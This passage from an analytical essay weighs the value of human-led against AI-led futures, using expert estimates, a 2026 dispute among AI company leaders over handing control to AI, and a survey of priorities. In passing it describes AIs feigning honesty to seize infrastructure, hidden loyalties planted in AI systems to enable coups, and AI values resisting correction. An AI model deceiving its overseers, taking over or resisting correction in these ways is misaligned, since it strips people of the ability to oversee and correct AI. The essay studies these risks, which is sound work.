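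A handover could also be temporary. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that if it happens early, there should be a legal process through which people could take back control. This would protect against an honest AI that made mistakes, but it would work only while the AIs obeyed the law. If they had only pretended to be honest and already controlled the infrastructure, people would have no way to make them give up control.

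He also challenges the claim that human control is the cautious choice. People have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods, so leaving power with them might also be irreversible. He doesn't see why leaving power with people, who might later pass it to AIs, is safer than giving it to AIs, which might later pass it back. One answer is that his own conditions call for testing before anyone hands over most decisions, and people can't insist on tests once they have lost control.

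The harder objection is that an option is worth having only if the people who hold it would use it well. Someone who distrusts people has to distrust their choice of successor too. People might never hand over power, because they like being in charge, or they might hand it to an AI that flatters them. The same objection applies to the hope that wiser descendants would decline to settle space if settlement did more harm than good.

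We can use the earlier numbers to see how much this matters. A good handover is worth 0.5, no handover is worth 0.1, and a bad handover or a takeover is worth 0.05.

| How people would use the option | Good handover | Bad handover | No handover | H | Stakes (H − A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They can't hand over | – | – | 100% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Wisely | 50% | 10% | 40% | 0.295 | 0.245 |
| Rarely, and often badly | 5% | 20% | 75% | 0.11 | 0.06 |
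| Carelessly | 5% | 60% | 35% | 0.09 | 0.04 |

If people would choose wisely, having the option to hand AI power makes preventing a takeover almost five times as valuable. If they would rarely hand over power, and often do it badly when they did, the option adds only 0.01. If they are careless enough, they would do better without it. With these values, the option helps as long as a bad handover is less than eight times as likely as a good one.

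Even a small chance of a good handover can matter to someone with a very low opinion of people. Suppose a future without a handover would be worth only 0.03, which is worse than a takeover. With the probabilities in the third row, H would be 0.0575, slightly higher than A. But if the chance of a good handover fell below about 3.4%, with the chance of a bad one still at 20%, a takeover would be worth more. The option argument therefore works for most pessimists, but not for one who is sure that people would never choose a good successor.

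The case for testing an AI before handing over power is also weakest for the people most attracted to handover, who expect the least from human control. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of being sincere, and handing over immediately is worth 0.275. With a perfect test, people would keep control if the AI failed. For someone who puts the value of human control (H) at 0.1, the test would raise the expected value only to 0.30, and a 10% chance of a takeover during testing would cancel the gain. For someone with H at 0.4, it would raise the value to 0.45, which would be well worth the same risk.

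Waiting may not preserve the option either, if people lose control through gradual disempowerment before anyone chooses a successor. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, gives his own view that the AI industry shares a "silent consensus" that competition will push people aside and end human primacy. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him explaining that people share this consensus because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they agree it is good.

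### The dispute of November 2026

This argument reached the heads of the largest AI companies in late 2026. On 22 November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Three days later, citing people familiar with internal discussions, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

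Mills also collected remarks by Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases." But Amodei had also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they decided less well. Supporters of handing over safety-critical decisions point to self-driving cars, arguing that it makes sense for people to drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer. Crash records can settle that question because nearly everyone agrees on what counts as a crash, but there is no comparable record for judging which government made the best use of a galaxy.

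Amodei answered the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that Axios had confused AI governing society with AI completing a task from start to finish, such as designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its reporting. Amodei also compared rule by AI to autocracy. He said that even if autocrats made better decisions, which he doubts, society shouldn't give up self-determination for efficiency or security. A pessimist about human judgement could accept this argument, because it doesn't depend on people being good at governing.

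In AI development, it may be hard to separate governing from completing a task. Amodei said it wouldn't be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision. Yet The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports that, according to Anthropic's stock-market filing, Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September and each version speeds up the next. Each contribution is a task, but together they help determine what later systems will be like.

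Castro reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea". On 30 November he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes their reason, which is that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) adds that OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. That would keep open the option of a later handover, provided rival companies accepted the same limits.

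Amodei had accused unnamed rivals of using phrases like "human control and agency" without changing what they build. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with that criticism. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. The blogger TheZvi, in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds Amodei's denial consistent with his other public statements, but thinks no leading company has a workable plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligence. He knows of no alternative to handover that isn't at least as bad, except not building superintelligence.

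In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes someone at a large AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He said he didn't prefer this outcome, but it was better than everyone dying, and he couldn't see where else superintelligence would lead. He accepted AI rule because he no longer expected people to have a choice, not because he thought they would govern badly.

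## How far do researchers disagree, and what does it change in their work?

Published estimates of the value of a human-led future range from a millionth of what is possible to about two-thirds of it. Estimates for an AI-led future range from below zero to about a ninth. Some of that spread reflects real disagreement, and some arises because researchers measured different things.

### Soares's seven kinds of future

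In a 2022 essay, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, sorted possible futures into seven categories.

| Category | How good the future is |
|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95% of the potential value |
| Weak Utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious, merely human civilisations |
| Pretty Good | At least as good as filling it with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 |
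| Conscious Meh | No worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience |
| Unconscious Meh | No worse than an empty universe, with little or no experience |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty universe |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physics allows |

Soares then compared four possible controllers: people who had solved the problem of aiming superintelligence at what they would ideally want, people who never built superintelligence, a random alien species with its own AI, and a misaligned AI. He expected the first to do drastically better than the second. He thought it plausible, though much harder to predict, that people without superintelligence would do drastically better than the aliens. He ranked the misaligned AI last because he expected it, by default, to leave a "valueless wasteland", which puts A at about 0.

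Both of Soares's human scenarios differ from H. The first assumes that people have already aimed superintelligence at the right things, so it is close to the best feasible future by definition. But H also has to cover people who control their AI perfectly and want something mediocre. Using the second scenario for H would mostly mean using a forecast about aliens, because in it Soares gave a 50% chance that evolved aliens would overrun us, a 30% chance that a misaligned AI built by aliens would, and only a 20% chance that people would keep their part of the universe.

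His categories also don't convert into a single number. Suppose a takeover had a 90% chance of leading to Unconscious Meh, worth 0, and a 10% chance of leading to Pretty Good, a universe of fairly happy lives. If Pretty Good is worth half of the best feasible future, A is 0.05. If it is worth a thousandth, A is 0.0001.

### Greenblatt's fractions and Wei Dai's doubt

In 2024, alignment researchers discussed online whether a world with aligned AI would be better by their own values. Greenblatt compared other outcomes with a future he controlled himself, guided by his own idealised values. He wrote that "human control vs me control only loses like 1/3 of the value", and that for AI control it was "more like 1/9 of the value". Both figures leave out trade with distant civilisations, and he called them "incredibly unconfident".

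Greenblatt's wording is ambiguous, but he most likely meant that people would keep two-thirds of the value and AIs a ninth, which makes the stakes the difference, 5/9, or about 0.56. If he meant that people would keep a third and AIs a ninth, the stakes would be 2/9, or about 0.22. He is unlikely to have meant that AI control would lose only a ninth, because that would make it better than human control, and he had just said that he would probably like AI values less.

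His H is high because he expects more than half of the computing power that people control across the galaxies to serve the results of careful, altruistic reflection. His A is above zero partly because of trade. He guessed that half the value of AI control would come from bargains with other civilisations and half from what the AI wanted. Adding trade would therefore roughly double the figure of one ninth, though human control would also gain from trade.

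Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, asked why Greenblatt thought these values were positive at all. Dai's best guess was that A is negative, though he was very uncertain and gave no figure. He guessed this partly because he gives some weight to suffering-focused ethics. He also thought a misaligned AI might compete with better civilisations for influence far beyond our part of the universe, for example by manipulating vulnerable AIs elsewhere. If most of what our descendants achieve comes from such influence, the harm could far outweigh any good the AI did here.

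Greenblatt replied that extortion probably affects less than 5% of usable resources, while gains from trade might be worth 10% of the value of our universe. He also expected that, per unit of computing power, the suffering an AI caused incidentally would be much less bad than the best experiences are good. Neither had evidence about how distant civilisations behave, so this part of the disagreement is unlikely to be resolved soon.

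### From a tenth to a millionth

MacAskill has changed his estimate of the value of the human-led future twice. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it could be. According to Forethought, he raised this to closer to 10% because of early versions of the arguments about convergence and moral trade, then lowered it to between 5% and 10% after studying them in more depth. He is still pessimistic, but his latest estimate is at least five times his first.

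Tyler John gave a far lower figure in Tremlett's March 2025 symposium. He expected civilisation from Earth, if it spreads through space, to achieve about 0.0001% of all possible value. This isn't strictly H, because he didn't exclude civilisations run by AI. He thought our descendants would use the energy of the stars for copies of human minds or for digital slaves, which he considered very inefficient ways to create value.

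MacAskill asked whether John thought that people with John's values would control less than a millionth of future resources. John answered that perhaps nobody else shares his exact values, and that tiny differences in what people choose to compute will greatly change how much value they create. MacAskill then imagined himself as Galactic Emperor, about to fill the universe with whatever he thought best, and asked whether John would prefer a 99.9% chance of extinction and a 0.1% chance of making the choice himself. John accepted that, depending on the facts, he might have to value his own judgement "potentially nonillions as much".

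MacAskill's better objection was that an estimate as low as one in a million is hard to maintain unless you are almost certain of the theory behind it. John tested this with invented probabilities. He gave a 1 in 30 chance that people who hold his general kind of view end up agreeing on the details, and supposed that 1 in 20 powerful people would come to hold it. The expected share is then 1/600, or about 0.17%, which is nearly 1,700 times his original figure. He said this made him a bit less pessimistic.

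At the other extreme, one defender of Soares's essay predicted that an ideal process of reflection starting from their own brain would reach the same answers as one starting from everyone's. On that view, almost any group could decide what to value, as long as it reflected well.

| Source | Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2018 | Share of the value lost by building unaligned AI that valuable AI goals would recover | About 25% |
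| MacAskill, 2022 | Future given survival, relative to the best feasible | Under 1% |
| Soares, 2022 | Default future under misaligned AI | About 0 |
| Greenblatt, 2024 | Human control, relative to his own control | 2/3, or possibly 1/3 |
| Greenblatt, 2024 | AI control, relative to his own control | 1/9 |
| Wei Dai, 2024 | Future under misaligned AI | Below 0 |
| John, 2025 | Future of a spacefaring civilisation from Earth, relative to all possible value | 0.0001% |
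| MacAskill, 2025 | Future given survival, relative to the best feasible | 5–10% |
| Bentham's Bulldog, 2026 | World that nobody guides by a moral view, relative to the optimal one | Under 1% |

### Where the spread comes from

Subtracting one person's A from another's H can give absurd results when they use different scales. MacAskill assigns 1 to the best feasible future, while Greenblatt assigns it to a future he runs himself. The middle of MacAskill's range for H is 0.075 and Greenblatt's A is 0.111, so the stakes would be −0.036 and a takeover would improve the future, which neither of them believes. Whatever makes MacAskill's H low might also lower Greenblatt's A if he used MacAskill's scale.

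An invented example can help separate the sources of disagreement. Suppose that value is proportional to the amount of resources used well, and that people would use 10% of available resources well and AIs 1%. Each row below changes one assumption.

| Change | H | A | Stakes (H − A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| AIs would use nothing well | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| AIs would cause enough suffering to make A negative | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
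| People would use half of everything well | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| People would do no better than AIs | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Value stops growing once 5% of resources are well used | 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Whether the value of an AI-led future (A) is 0.01 or 0 hardly matters here, so Soares and someone slightly more hopeful about AI could agree on almost everything. A matters much more if it can be well below zero, as Wei Dai suspects, or if the value of a human-led future (H) is tiny. On John's original figure for H, even an AI-led future worth two millionths would be better than the human-led one.

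In the last row, only the moral theory has changed. Everyone still agrees about what people and AIs would do, but the stakes are almost nine times as large. MacAskill and John have a similar disagreement. MacAskill finds it hard to believe that a happy civilisation confined to our solar system would have almost none of the possible value, though he also thinks every alternative view has serious problems. John accepts that it would have almost none. When another participant asked whether their dispute was mainly empirical, John said it was partly empirical too, because he expects superintelligent descendants to pursue their own interests rather than very good things.

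The symposium also included Michael St Jules, an independent researcher who thinks creating happy people is not good in itself, although people who will exist anyway should have good lives. On his view, preventing extinction mainly benefits the billions who would otherwise die. A takeover differs from extinction because vast numbers of minds could exist whether humans or AI end up in control, and how well their lives go matters.

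Different forecasts about AI consciousness widen the range of estimates for A. MacAskill thought there was at least an 80% chance that a takeover would leave many conscious AIs. Greg Colbourn expected a single AI with no experiences and no interest in anything people value. MacAskill's 80% isn't an estimate of A, because conscious AIs could still waste nearly everything.

### What leaders in the field want more of

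A February 2026 survey shows how some people in the field would turn such views into priorities. The respondents were 59 leaders and thinkers due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a private meeting about catastrophic risks, who agreed to share their answers. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%.

These figures don't estimate how much value would be lost. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which "may not in itself mean that the future will be bad". Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if the preferences humans hold after reflection still had a major influence on it.

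The survey then asked whether people working on existential risk should, "on the current margin", direct more or fewer resources to various problems. Answers ran from −2 for "much less" to +2 for "much more".

| Problem | Mean score |
|---|---|
| People using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state | +0.78 |
| Making surviving futures better | +0.51 |
| Takeover by misaligned AI | −0.14 |

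Forty-three of the 59 respondents wanted more or much more work on human takeover. On misaligned AI, those who expected AI to be able to do over 90% of jobs by 2032 leaned towards more resources, while those who expected this later leaned substantially towards fewer. When respondents chose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources, only 15% picked technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth of 14.

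The question was about where the next dollar or researcher should go, so the answers don't show that the group thinks takeover by AI matters less than takeover by people. Someone might consider misaligned AI the greatest danger, but think the next researcher should work on something else because more people are already working on it. One critic pointed out that the question was also unclear. Some respondents may have wanted every field to grow, while others may have assumed a fixed budget, so that more for one field would mean less for another.

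The same critic objected to the sample. He thought the invited group represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety, and that the reading list had included prominent memos calling for more work on human takeover. An organiser accepted that the group was selected but replied that many people probably answered before reading the memos, and that attendees' votes had decided which memos got the most attention. Another commenter named five schools of thought that might be missing, including campaigners for a pause and academic machine-learning researchers. An attendee thought about two and a half of the five were decently represented.

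The answers may also be out of date. People responded five months before AI models began attacking real organisations during tests, and those attacks could have changed opinions about how much more work misaligned AI needs.

### The Existential Choices debate

For a week in March 2025, Tremlett (2025, *Announcing*) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum a related question. Readers marked on a line how far they agreed that extra effort would do more good by making "our" extinction less likely than by improving futures where extinction is avoided.

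The statement's footnote defined "our" as referring to intelligent life from Earth, so an AI that killed everyone and built its own civilisation could count as survival. The comments collected in *Discussion Thread* (Tremlett, 2025) show that this definition led people with similar concerns to vote in opposite directions. Owen Cotton-Barratt thought that AI risk deserved the most attention but voted against the statement, because reducing that risk mostly improves futures in which some intelligence survives. William Kiely thought the footnote defied common sense, so he ignored it and voted fairly strongly in favour. We therefore can't infer from the votes how many people wanted to prioritise preventing takeover.

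Other voters disagreed about what work could achieve rather than about H itself. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research voted halfway towards full agreement because he thought improving good futures was probably more important but much less tractable. Derek Shiller voted almost fully against because he thought few people are working out how to reach a worthwhile future, and their choices might effectively lock one in.

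MacAskill made a similar argument from neglect. The US government values a statistical life at around $10 million, which implies that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to make a catastrophe that killed all of them a tenth of a percentage point less likely. Nobody has a comparable desire to see distant galaxies used well. Tremlett doubted that a figure officials use for much smaller risks could support this argument. But MacAskill's conclusion requires only that people care much more about staying alive than about distant galaxies, which seems safe to assume. MacAskill also recalled that work on AI takeover had once looked intractable to him, until years of research and new organisations proved him wrong.

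Some people thought the comparison was unhelpful. *jackva's quick takes* argued that few projects fall predictably on one side of it, and that debating it in public made the movement look out of touch. When a participant in the symposium asked what anyone would do differently, the forum user OscarD found it surprisingly hard to think of examples, since a more cautious transition to superintelligence would both prevent disasters and improve what follows. He did find some differences at a finer scale. AI control, which limits what an untrustworthy system can do, looks especially good to someone focused on preventing extinction, while work on the rights of digital minds looks better to someone focused on the quality of the future.

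### Which work follows from which view

The differences are easier to see when the question is about takeover rather than extinction.

| View | Work it favours |
|---|---|
| People would use the future well and AIs would waste it | Preventing takeover, including by slowing AI development |
| A few people with obedient AI would be as bad as a misaligned AI | Preventing human tyranny |
| People would waste most of the future but could do better | Better institutions, AI advice, and rules for space and digital minds |
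| Takeover is likely, and its outcome could vary greatly | Giving AI good values, so that a failure does less harm |
| Suffering counts for much more than happiness | Avoiding the worst outcomes, whoever is in control |

Soares's priorities fit the first row. He wanted people to begin with what he called the "easy" alignment problem of getting an early powerful AI to do one limited task, which is to stop others from building dangerous AI. Humanity could then take as long as it needed to solve the hard problem of aiming superintelligence at open-ended goals. He thought giving up superintelligence forever would also be a catastrophe, because it would make the future orders of magnitude worse than it could be.

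Preventing human tyranny requires different measures. Forethought describes three ways AI could help someone stage a coup: AI systems could be personally loyal to a leader, someone could hide such loyalties inside systems that others trust, or a small group could get exclusive access to AI that excels at strategy, hacking or weapons design. Possible defences include training AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, limiting even senior executives' access to the most capable models, and buying military AI from several suppliers.

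Giving AI good values could raise both H and A. If people stay in control, an AI adviser with good character might talk a president out of a selfish decision that a sycophantic adviser would help carry out. If people lose control, an AI that cares about them a little might take over without violence and leave them a flourishing society on Earth. Its values would also determine whether it filled the galaxies with paperclips, simulated torture of its enemies, or happy minds.

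MacAskill would like AI to be unsure about morality and to want whatever turns out to be good. He argues that an AI with a slightly wrong way of reasoning might correct itself, while one with slightly wrong values would probably try to preserve them. But he doubts that companies will build such an AI, because they want predictable models that avoid controversy. It might also be less willing to let people correct it.

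Pessimism about people can decide whether that risk looks worth taking. Suppose the chance of takeover is 20% and A is 0.02. Suppose also that training AI to pursue the good would raise H by 0.01 and A to 0.05, but would raise the chance of takeover to 25%. The expected value of the future would then rise from 0.084 to 0.095 for someone who initially puts H at 0.1, but fall from 0.644 to 0.62 for someone who puts it at 0.8. If Greenblatt is right that a takeover would kill half of all people, the extra risk would also kill 200 million people in expectation, which remains an objection to the training despite the pessimist's long-run gain.

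Someone worried mainly about suffering would accept such a trade only if the new values made the worst outcomes less likely. They might prefer an AI with dull goals to one that almost shares our values, because an AI that gets our values slightly wrong could cause great suffering.

A high chance of takeover doesn't settle the choice either. *Focusing on flourishing even when survival is unlikely* points out that a project can also change how good survival would be. Colbourn objects that efforts to improve later institutions won't have time to work if misaligned superintelligence is close, as he believes it is.

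People don't always choose their work according to their estimates. On John's original figures, a 1% better chance of using 1% of the universe in the best way would be worth 100 times as much as preventing extinction. He has funded research on the moral status of digital minds, and was most excited about ways to align AI democratically. But he said he spends more of his resources on reducing extinction risk, partly because he would "really prefer not to die" in his 30s.
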